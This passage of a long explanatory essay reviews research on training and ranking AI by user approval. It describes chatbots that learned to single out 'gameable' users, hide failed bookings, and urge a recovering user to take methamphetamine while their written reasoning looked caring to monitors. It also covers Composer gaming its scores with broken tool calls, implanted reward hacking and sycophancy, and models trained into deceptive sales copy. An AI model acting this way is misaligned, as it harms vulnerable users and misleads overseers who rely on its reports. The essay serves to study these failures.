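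- When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, it learned to use the colour, again faster than it had learned to use the word "gullible".

The word "gullible" may have slowed learning by making the safety-trained chatbot more careful. The colour result shows that the clue need not relate to vulnerability. The model can use any detail that correlates with how people rate replies, including those in the user profiles described earlier. The team compares the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model to appear only after a particular cue, except that here the behaviour came from ordinary ratings.

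Using paid annotators offers some protection against manipulation. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. This protection is weaker when annotators hold the conversations themselves, because their messages give the model clues about them.

### Safety data and an AI judge

Williams and colleagues tried two ways of preventing the harm. The first was to mix examples from two public safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, into every round of training. Harmful behaviour fell only slightly, even when safety data made up 75% of the training material. The safety examples may not have resembled the conversations in which harmful behaviour was rewarded, so the chatbot could have learned to behave safely in one kind of conversation and harmfully in the other.

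The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. One version used a general instruction, another used a long list of principles, and a third rated harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. In a fourth version, the researchers used the removed conversations as thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best, and combining their strengths did not work reliably.

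Filtering backfired most clearly in the booking setting. The chatbot stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but learned to steer people away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. A traveller would eventually discover that a booking didn't exist, but might never suspect that the chatbot had raised the weather because its database connection had failed. The judge missed many of these replies, even though it could see that the booking had failed and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception.

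In therapy talk and politics, the conversations that passed the judge were much less harmful than the chatbot's average output, but a chatbot trained on them still produced harmful replies. A plausible explanation is that, among the borderline conversations, slightly more encouraging replies still earned better ratings, and the chatbot extended the trend. This is a problem for the filter view, because training brought out the behaviour even though the judge had removed the worst examples of it.

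### Why standard tests missed the problem

The team ran the trained chatbots on two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues and on RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often a model completes a sentence offensively. One sycophancy test adds a user's opinion to a quiz question, and the other checks whether feedback on a poem, argument or solution becomes more positive when the user says they like it.

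Test scores often barely changed, even for chatbots trained entirely on gameable users. The therapy chatbot trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference from the original model. The chatbot trained with added safety data scored better than the one trained without it, but it was still harmful in therapy conversations. A developer who relied on the tests would have concluded that the safety data had worked.

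The harmful behaviour carried over to new topics and sometimes to entirely different settings. For example, the chatbot trained to give advice on risky acts also lied about bookings. The tests probably missed the behaviour because quiz questions and half-finished sentences contain none of the cues that had come to trigger it. GPT-4o-mini could recognise the overt cases in therapy and politics when given conversations like those used in training, but outside evaluators don't usually have access to such conversations.

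Newer tests come closer to what a developer would need. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments in which people in the United States, Britain and India talked to AI models about public policy, finance and health. The experiments measured how often a model used manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and choices changed, and some of the choices had real stakes. But averages over ordinary participants could hide behaviour directed at 2% of users, so such a test would have to include enough of those users, or the clues that identify them, to reveal it.

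### Reasoning that justified the harm

The team also asked a therapy chatbot trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training. In one case, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days asked whether a small dose would get him through the week. When the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot's guidance, the chatbot wrote in its reasoning that he needed the drug to keep his job and that it would leave out the negative consequences. It then told him to take the drug. When the notes described him as open to other ways of handling stress, it advised him not to.

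The written reasoning almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues called this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after people's habit of justifying what they already want to do. They then tried to make justification impossible by adding that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill this user. The chatbot still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 replies, sometimes writing that the doctors were wrong. In rare cases, it wrote that it wanted to exploit the user's weaknesses or keep control over him.

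Reading a model's reasoning is therefore an unreliable way to catch this problem, since a monitor looking for stated bad intentions would usually find concern for the user. It is much less clear how well the reasoning reflects the way the chatbot reached its decision, because other research has found that models' written reasoning can differ from the process that produces their answers. The team also instructed the chatbot to keep questioning its motives until it reached the "root" of them. They admit this instruction was extreme, and it may have led the chatbot to write about hidden aims.

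### Objections to the experiment

The most obvious objection is that no real person took part. Williams and colleagues reply that repeatedly deploying such chatbots would be costly and ethically difficult, and that Wen and colleagues found similar effects with real evaluators in lower-stakes tasks. They also argue that the simulation need not represent most users, because a small minority of gameable users is enough to produce the effect. This is a good reply to the claim that the result could never happen, but it doesn't show how often it would. The simulated users also provided much better training data than real users would. Every conversation received a rating, and users in each group followed the same instruction about what to reward. Real users rate few messages and are often inconsistent, so a chatbot would probably need many more examples to learn the same pattern.

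A related objection is that the team built the harm into the reward. For example, the instructions for a gameable user with a spending problem said that he would like the chatbot to affirm his decision to overspend. The booking tool failed every time, and risky acts reliably led to good experiences. The team accepts that parts of the set-up are unrealistic and says the aim was to show that harmful behaviour can emerge, not to measure how common it is. It also points out that this behaviour was not guaranteed, since the chatbot had to overcome its safety training. In the booking task, the chatbot's instructions forbade it to give ticket details that it had not obtained from the tool. But they also said that users would not know about an error unless the chatbot mentioned one, which made it easier for the chatbot to learn to lie. The objection still holds for real feedback, because the experiment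 shows what training does when some users reward harm, but not whether real users do.

The objection that the model was too small is weaker. The team repeated the training with the 2, 9 and 27 billion parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, and harmful behaviour rose significantly in all of them, with less tuning of the method. These are still small models from 2024. A much larger model might retain its safety training better, but it might also recognise gameable users better. The team expects stronger training methods to make the problem worse, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

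The objection that the clues were too obvious is the weakest, because the chatbot also learned whom to target from users' favourite colours and from conversation alone. But its targeting was less precise when the opening messages were identical. It behaved harmfully in a fifth of conversations with ordinary users, so a developer would have a good chance of noticing.

### Evidence from real users

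*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines whether real users reward harmful replies, which the simulation left open, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude. A classifier identified conversations with moderate or severe "disempowerment potential", meaning a risk of distorting users' beliefs or values or leading them to act against those values. Users' ratings of these conversations included a higher proportion of thumbs-up than their ratings of conversations in general, and the pattern was similar across subject areas.

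This makes it more plausible that gameable users exist, but the comparison has important weaknesses. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who bring personal troubles to a chatbot may also be more grateful for any answer. Finally, the analysis provides evidence about what users approve of, but it involved no training on the ratings, so it doesn't show what a model would learn from them.

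Results from products that do train on users' reactions are mixed. The best-known case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025. In the Meta experiment that optimised for hearts, Han and colleagues read samples of the new replies and concluded that, apart from the needless goodbyes, the signal mainly affected the chatbot's personality. This is evidence against the idea that real feedback quickly produces blatant manipulation, but it provides little evidence about targeted manipulation, because a general reading of replies could easily miss behaviour that only a small group of users sees.

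Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer* describes how Composer, a coding model, learned to avoid bad scores when the company trained it on real use. Cursor had been discarding examples with incorrect tool calls, such as a faulty request to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could not count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating broken calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Like the chatbot that raised doubts about a trip, it avoided a bad score by not attempting the task. However, Cursor doesn't suggest that Composer changed anyone's beliefs or singled out vulnerable users.

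Williams and colleagues add that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful occurred on some of the few platforms publicly known to train on user reactions. They think the training could have contributed. This remains a suspicion without records of what the models learned from which users. Another possible explanation is that companion apps attract more vulnerable people.

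## Is ranking existing content safer than training a generator?

Ranking is safer than training when harmful items are rare and the pool of content stays the same. A program that only chooses among existing replies can't produce a new kind of flattery. Training can, and the therapy chatbots trained on simulated thumbs-up ratings came to encourage behaviour they had almost never encouraged before. But social media feeds choose from enormous pools, and the people and programs that add to them can learn from what ranked highly.

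### What a fixed pool rules out

Suppose a generator gives harmful replies 1% of the time. A developer draws 16 replies to each message and shows the user the one with the highest approval score. The user can see a harmful reply only if at least one of the 16 is harmful. If $p$ is the generator's harmful share and $N$ is the number of draws, the harmful share of what users see is at most

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

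which is 14.9% here. This is the worst case, in which every harmful reply outscores every sound one. If the scores favour sound replies, selection lowers the share instead, as the best-of-N theorem implies. Training has no ceiling of this kind, because a longer run can keep multiplying the odds.

Suppose the developer then retrains the generator to reproduce the winning replies and repeats the procedure. The harmful share starts the second round at 14.9% and, in the worst case, ends it at about 92%. Each of the 16 replies in the second round scores as well as the best of 16 original replies, so two rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of 256, and three rounds to choosing the best of 4,096.

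| Harmful share at the start | Worst case after 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 2.5% | 34% |

Rarity delays the rise of harmful content but doesn't prevent it. These figures assume that the generator reproduces the selected outputs perfectly, but each round of real retraining usually loses some fidelity.

The limit on ranking also weakens as $N$ grows. A chatbot might choose among 16 replies, but a feed might fill ten places from a thousand candidate posts. If 1% of those posts are harmful, those ten could fill the whole visible feed without anyone having written a new post.

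### How far selection moves the output

Researchers measure the movement away from the base model with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each reply that users see, they take the logarithm of how many times more probable selection has made it, and then average these logarithms. For best-of-N the result, as mentioned earlier, is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Shapira and colleagues show that best-of-N multiplies the probability of a reply by $N U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the base model's replies that score no higher. Among the winners, $\log U$ averages $-1/N$, so the KL divergence from the base model is $\log N - (N-1)/N$. This formula is exact if no two replies have the same score, and otherwise it is an upper limit. It gives zero for one draw and about 1.84 for 16.

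The divergence measures how far the distribution of replies has moved, regardless of whether the change is harmful. For $N = 16$ it is 1.84 whether the score rewards correction or flattery. Two methods with the same divergence can also carry different risks. If 1% of replies are harmful at the start, best-of-16 can raise that share to 14.9% at most, but a generator trained to the same divergence could give harmful replies about 55% of the time. This is because training can change only the harmful share, whereas best-of-N also favours the higher-scoring replies among the harmless ones.

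### What Twitter's ranking chose

Social media feeds rank content by approval on a large scale. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) audited the feed of Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or staying on a tweet for two minutes.

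In February 2023 the team recruited 806 American users, some of whom took part more than once, and collected 1,730 responses. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each user, and covered the screen so the user couldn't read them. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then saw both sets mixed in random order. They judged the emotions in each tweet, and said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets, they also judged whether the writer was hostile to the other side.

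| Measure | Most recent tweets | Tweets ranked by engagement | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger in all tweets (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Anger in political tweets (0 to 4) | 1.13 | 1.44 | +0.75 |
| Tweets hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |
| Users wanted such tweets, all topics (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| Users wanted such tweets, politics only (−1 to 1) | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |

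The ranked tweets also made readers angrier and left them with a worse view of their political opponents. Both feeds contained about the same number of political tweets, but the ones the algorithm selected were angrier.

This supports the claim that ranking only finds existing content, since Twitter's algorithm wrote none of these tweets, but it is weak evidence that ranking simply gives people what they want. Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, yet users in the audit preferred the political tweets they would have seen without it. On other topics, users' behaviour and stated preferences roughly agreed.

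The gap was modest. Even for the ranked political tweets, users said they wanted more like them far more often than they said they didn't. Their survey answers also weren't carefully considered judgements, because nobody asked them to check whether the tweets were true. The audit shows that ranking favoured divisive material, but it doesn't show that ranking favoured falsehoods, because an angry tweet can be accurate and worth reading.

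The audit is limited evidence about approval in general for two reasons. The participants were crowdworkers willing to install an extension, and they were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The algorithm may also have used more than users' reactions to rank tweets. It amplified Elon Musk's tweets far more than anyone else's. Around that time, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost them, which Musk denied.

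### Ranking by what people say they want

The team then simulated a different feed. For each user, they took the roughly twenty tweets from both sets, scored each one 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the user wanted to see such tweets, and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and fewer partisan or hostile tweets.

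Nearly all of the fall in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility fell because users rejected attacks on their own side, while attacks on their opponents stayed about as common as before. The new feed also left users feeling no better about their opponents than Twitter's did. The users' preference for their own side resembles the raters' preference for agreement, except that the users knew what they were choosing. Someone who holds the filter view could fairly say that the simulation gave people the one-sided feed they wanted.

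The team reduced the problem by breaking ties between tweets with the same score in favour of those that weren't hostile to the other political side. Hostile tweets became much rarer, without an increase in tweets from the user's own side. The simulation had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked half of them for engagement. A platform choosing from a larger pool might find civil posts by opponents that people would be glad to see.

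### Later feed experiments

The Twitter audit compared feeds at a single moment. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment by William Brady and colleagues on Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Around the 2024 presidential election, they randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed the newest posts first, and the third gave less prominence to toxic posts and very frequent posters and more to posts likely to start constructive dialogue.

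Compared with the newest-first feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Its users also came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. After the election, users of the third feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed. Because the researchers controlled the algorithm, the experiment gives stronger evidence than the audit did that ranking by engagement caused the difference. Bluesky's users lean left, however, so the effect may be larger or smaller on other networks.

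Ranking can also change how people feel about each other without adding any posts. In a field experiment on X, published in November 2025, researchers moved hostile political posts up or down people's feeds. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that warmth towards the other side shifted by about two degrees on a "feeling thermometer", a standard survey scale. That is a small change for one person, but a platform's ranking reaches nearly everyone who uses it.

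Part of the problem is which reactions a platform counts as approval. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users with the values those users stated. 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds* reports that the clearest mismatch appeared when people replied to posts. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but Epstein said there was some evidence that the algorithm learned more from them than from more common reactions.

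People often reply to a post because they object to it. If a platform counts those replies as approval, it will show them more posts like the one they objected to. A generator trained to attract replies would have the same problem, because the problem comes from treating replies as approval, whether the platform ranks content or generates it.

### Why the pool changes

The bound for a fixed pool does not hold on a platform because ranking affects what enters the pool next. One way it does this is by changing which accounts users follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned X users to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 people completed the study.

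Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement and moved some political opinions to the right, though it didn't significantly change party loyalty or hostility between parties. Of those who switched, 11.7% followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect, and Gauthier and colleagues found that users kept following the accounts it had led them to.

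A change in political opinion isn't a harm in itself. The more relevant result is that the ranked feed changed which accounts people followed, and therefore which posts appeared in their chronological feed. This may explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effects when it switched the ranking off. A platform that turns its ranking off in response to complaints might therefore still show people posts from accounts they followed because of the ranking.

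Ranking can also lead human creators to produce more harmful content. *Hostility towards outsiders motivates engagement on social media* (Hedrih, 2025) reports an analysis of nearly three million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of the US Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political group twice as often as posts about their own. A politician's staff who check which posts did well would have a reason to write more attacks, even if nobody at the platform wanted that.

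Creators may have an incentive without responding to it. In the Bluesky experiment, the engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. This is evidence against fast adaptation by ordinary users, but weaker evidence about professionals, who track their engagement and have money or votes at stake. The experiment also changed what participants saw but not how widely their own posts were shown, so they had no new reward to learn from.

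If creators adapt, comparisons between feeds will understate the effect of ranking. Milli and colleagues point out that the chronological feed draws on the same creators, so any extra anger they have learned to produce appears in both feeds and cancels out.

Automated generators can adapt much faster than people. To adapt its advertising model, Meta needed only a record of which earlier texts had won more clicks. If the trained model's output goes back into the same competition and the developer repeats the training, the feed and the generator together form the loop in the two-round example. Neither the feed team nor the generator team has to intend this, and each could truthfully describe its own part as harmless.

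### Training on the selected replies

The same company often ranks a generator's outputs and then trains the generator on the results. In rejection sampling, developers train the generator to imitate its own best-of-N outputs, meaning the highest-ranked output from each set of N. Africa and Mani (2026) note in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* that developers used repeated rejection sampling or best-of-N selection to train Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5.

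Their paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, mainly studies methods that train a model to agree with itself, but it includes a test of rejection sampling. They deliberately gave four small language models one of four faults:

- Reward hacking, such as writing code that works only on the test cases.
- Emergent misalignment, which is broad misbehaviour that follows training on a narrow kind of bad example, here risky financial advice.
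- A spurious correlation, which made the model treat any restaurant review that mentions "ambiance" as positive.
- Sycophancy, in which the model confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems.

Each faulty model then wrote several replies to new prompts, an independently trained reward model picked the best reply to each prompt, and the faulty model trained on those replies. As a control, Africa and Mani trained the same models on a single reply per prompt, with no selection. They repeated each procedure with five random seeds, which gives 20 runs per fault.

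| Implanted fault | Change with selection, in points | Runs with a decrease | Change without selection, in points | Runs with a decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −6.2 | 13 of 20 | −7.1 | 14 of 20 |
| Emergent misalignment | −0.5 | 15 of 20 | −0.8 | 16 of 20 |
| Spurious correlation | +1.7 | 8 of 20 | +1.2 | 8 of 20 |
| Sycophancy | +1.5 | 2 of 20 | −0.7 | 6 of 20 |

Selection did not cause the fall in reward hacking and emergent misalignment, since both fell at least as much without it. Africa and Mani also treat these decreases as only suggestive. Sycophancy is the only fault whose average rose with selection and fell without it, and that rise is the only result in this test they consider statistically solid. They suggest that retraining disrupts cheating, which takes many fragile forms, while agreeing with the user is a single stable habit.

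The evidence that selection caused the increase is weaker than the evidence that an increase occurred. The control used each model's most probable reply, whereas most of the paper's selection methods chose among randomly varied replies, so selection may not be the only difference between the groups. Selection can amplify a fault only if higher-scoring replies tend to have more of it. Africa and Mani checked this for some of their methods and found mostly small differences between high-scoring and low-scoring replies, even for sycophancy. They didn't report this check for the outside reward model.

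An increase of 1.5 points is also small, and it came from one round of training on models that were already very sycophantic. The paper's main experiments used the models' own scores, judgements and revisions instead of an outside reward model. In those experiments, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in a raw 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, but fell by 0.2 points in the version Meta had already trained as an assistant. Earlier training may therefore protect a finished assistant against this kind of drift.

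That protection can fail when users strongly prefer harmful replies. Williams and colleagues also began with a finished Llama assistant, and training it to imitate its best-rated conversations was enough to make it harmful. A developer who moves from ranking replies to training on the top-ranked ones should therefore measure the reward tilt again after every round, because this training may make the generator harmful even if ranking its replies was safe.

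## What happens when content is written to win buyers, voters or followers?

A developer who trains a chatbot on its users' ratings is at least partly trying to serve those users. An advertisement, a campaign speech or a post written for likes serves whoever commissioned it, and the reader's approval is a means to a sale, a vote or a following. Sellers and candidates also compete for the same readers, and El and Zou (2025) argue in *Moloch's Bargain* that this competition makes language models deceptive even when nobody asks for deception. The title alludes to an essay about contests in which everyone sacrifices something valuable to keep up and nobody gets ahead.

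### Training on simulated shoppers, voters and followers

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

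The models' instructions required a pitch to stay true to the product description, a campaign statement to be faithful to the biography, and a post to be faithful to the facts. But they also called for text that would sell the product, be as compelling as possible or get the most likes.

The model wrote two versions of each item, and a simulated audience of 20 people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 people using short biographies, some of which described film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. The audience saw the two texts but not the source, so it could not tell an invented feature from a real one.

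El and Zou compared two ways of learning from these choices. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the version that most of the audience chose. Text feedback does this too, but also trains the model to predict what each audience member said about the two versions. The audience then chose between texts from the trained and untrained models, and GPT-4o checked the texts for harm using five set questions, which El and Zou call probes.

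### Matching each gain to its own harm

The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. Each pairing combines results from differently trained models. The sales gain comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, while the rise in deception comes from Llama after text feedback. The vote gain comes from Llama after text feedback, while the increases in disinformation and populist rhetoric come from Qwen after rejection fine-tuning. Only the social media figures all come from a single model, Qwen after text feedback. El and Zou left the abstract's figures unchanged for the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026.

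The "6.3% increase in sales" means that simulated shoppers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. It does not refer to actual sales. The table lists each win rate beside the harm found in the same model's texts.

| Task, model and method | Win rate against untrained model | Misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation | Populism (elections) or unsafe encouragement (social media) |
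|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 50.1% | 0.91% → 1.43% | – |
| Sales, Qwen, text feedback | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% | – |
| Sales, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 56.3% | 2.28% → 2.41% | – |
| Sales, Llama, text feedback | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% | – |
| Elections, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Elections, Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
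| Elections, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Elections, Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media, Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Social media, Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media, Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
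| Social media, Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but most of the rises were small. The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. It also comes from just one of El and Zou's three runs of the probe. In the other two runs, the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54%.

The largest relative increase is in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation went from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. This is the abstract's "188.6% more disinformation", and it is too large to dismiss as noise in the probe. Llama started out far worse than Qwen on the same measure and improved with training, but it still produced more disinformation than the trained Qwen. El and Zou average the four relative changes and get a rise of 71%. Averaging the rates instead gives a rise from 4.7% of posts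 to 5.2%, or 11%.

### What the probes detect

The disinformation probe checks only whether a text contains numbers or statistics that are not in the source. It would flag a post that put a bombing's death toll at 80 when the source article gave it as at least 78. It would also flag a correct figure that the model added from its training data, but would miss a false claim that contained no number. The populism probe checks for phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". El and Zou count these as harmful because they can scapegoat people and erode trust in institutions, but a candidate might mean them sincerely.

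El and Zou checked the probes against human labels on 100 examples, and 88 matched. The probe for unsafe encouragement did worst, missing four of ten harmful texts. Each probe was tested on only ten harmless examples, too few to reveal a false-alarm rate of 1% or 2%. The misrepresentation probe flagged only about 1–3% of all pitches, so even a false-alarm rate that low could account for many of the pitches it flagged.

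El and Zou repeated the whole experiment with an audience defined by age, sex, education, income and whether its members lived in a city. Populism and misrepresentation again rose for both models and both methods. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. They conclude that the size of the effect depends on the audience and the type of harm.

This second experiment also shows roughly how noisy the results are. The generator is never told who its audience is, so the untrained models should have had the same rates of harm in both experiments. The untrained Qwen's rate of social media disinformation was 1.66% in one and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. Chance or a different set of test articles could explain these gaps, which are as large as many of the changes in the table. The paper's standard deviations are often much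 smaller because they measure variation across repeated runs of the probe.

### Selection for harm or looser adherence to the source

Harm could have increased because the audience preferred harmful texts, which would be selection in the sense used so far. It could also have increased because training made the models less likely to follow the instruction to stay truthful, regardless of which texts the audience preferred.

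Misleading texts can explain only a small part of the trained models' success. Text feedback raised Llama's share of misleading pitches by 0.32 percentage points. If each of those extra pitches won every contest instead of half of them, the win rate would rise by 0.16 points, but it actually rose by 5.93. The same calculation for Qwen's posts with invented numbers gives at most 1.6 points out of 7.5. Most of the gain must have come from something the probes didn't flag, perhaps livelier writing. Training could still have selected for harm, because a trait can spread by winning slightly more often, even if it contributes little to the total gain.

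A second calculation suggests that selection wasn't the only cause. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the better of two versions. Even if every post with an invented number beat every post without one, this selection could raise the share of posts with invented numbers from 1.66% to at most 3.3%, but Qwen reached 3.97%. Unless that excess is chance, training must also have made the model less faithful to its source. Qwen's sales pitches fit this explanation too, since misrepresentation rose by more than half while the win rate barely moved from 50%.

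However, looser adherence can't be the whole explanation either. If training made models careless with facts, Llama should have invented more numbers in its posts, but it invented fewer with both methods and both audiences. Selection explains the populism results better, because they held across both models, methods and audiences, and the simulated voters could see populist language but had no way to tell that a number was invented.

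Most likely, both processes were at work, in proportions that differed by task. To separate them, El and Zou would have needed to train a model on versions picked at random, much as Africa and Mani trained their faulty models without selection. They could also have measured directly how much the reward favoured flagged texts, by comparing how often flagged and unflagged texts won when both described the same product. They report neither test.

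### A test with human shoppers

El and Zou checked one of their results with people. They used 49 pairs of product descriptions, each with one by the untrained Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked participants which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. The simulated shoppers chose it 55.9% of the time, so the simulation predicted people's average taste in sales copy well.

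This test gives almost no evidence about harm. With a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, about one of the 49 trained descriptions would have been misleading, too few for the votes to show whether people preferred misleading ones. Participants also didn't spend money or receive a product. El and Zou didn't run such a test for elections or social media, where people might already know something about the candidate or the news. They acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise made-up claims.

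The statistical evidence for the preference is also weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 implies. The calculation assumes that the 925 answers are independent, but they came from only 38 people judging the same 49 pairs.

### Rivalry between deployers

The competing texts in El and Zou's training came from the same model, so the experiment doesn't include rival sellers who react to each other. But the win rates show why such sellers would be tempted to adopt the trained model. Suppose two shops sell the same phone case and share the customers equally. If one adopts the trained Llama, it gets about 56% of the customers. The other can adopt the same model to win back the 6% it lost. The shops then split the customers equally again, but all customers read pitches from a model that misleads slightly more often.

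If only one shop gives up the trained model, it goes back to 44%. A single developer who sees quality falling can stop training, but a seller who stops while rivals continue loses customers. El and Zou add that the public usually bears the cost of deception, unless a court holds the seller liable.

Whether this becomes a race to the bottom depends on whether false claims benefit the people who make them in the long run. A buyer who was promised a silicone case and receives a hard plastic one can return it and leave a bad review. Competitors have a reason to expose false claims, and American law forbids deceptive trade practices. Voters can't return a candidate the way buyers return a product, and people who like a false post may never find out it was false. Competition is therefore likely to do the most damage where claims are hardest to check or the damage can't be undone.

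The race may also be easier to avoid than El and Zou suggest. If most of the trained model's advantage comes from style, a seller could keep the style, remove the invented features and lose very few customers. An honest seller would be at a serious disadvantage only where false claims themselves win sales, and the experiment doesn't show how common such markets are.

Model providers can also limit the race. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task as unsafe but allowed the sales and social media tasks. El and Zou also expect AI assistants to do more of people's shopping. Sellers would then optimise their pitches for the assistants' choices, and simulated shoppers would be a realistic audience.

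### Training a model to change people's minds

A campaign wants more than approval of its speech, since a voter can enjoy a speech and still vote for someone else. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) optimised directly for belief change and measured it in real people. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model argued for a position the researchers had assigned. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

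To make models more persuasive, the team trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's belief. At every turn, the persuading model drafted 12 replies (20 in the last experiment) and sent the one predicted to change the person's belief the most. This is best-of-N with predicted belief change in place of predicted approval. The team also trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations.

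GPT-4o with web search then checked 466,769 factual claims the models had made. Its accuracy ratings correlated strongly (0.84) with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. The table shows how persuasion and accuracy changed together.

| Comparison | Change in persuasive effect, in points | Change in share of accurate claims, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 with the reward model, against without | +2.32 | −2.22 |
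| Llama 3.1 imitating persuasive conversations, against not | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, against August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama 3.1 405B told to invent facts, against told to use facts | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

The reward model raised the persuasive effect of the smallest Llama, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o, a far larger model. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, possibly because their drafts were so similar that choosing between them made little difference.

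The biggest fall in the table came from changes OpenAI made to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025, not from the team's own training. OpenAI's methods are not public, so this comparison can't show whether training for approval caused the fall.

An instruction to argue with facts and evidence also had a large effect, moving people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. But when given this instruction, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 factual claims per conversation, and only 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

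In the conditions that the team predicted would be most persuasive, the models shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across all conditions. They also made 22.1 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and 29.7% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0%. That is between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one on average.

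### Why accuracy fell

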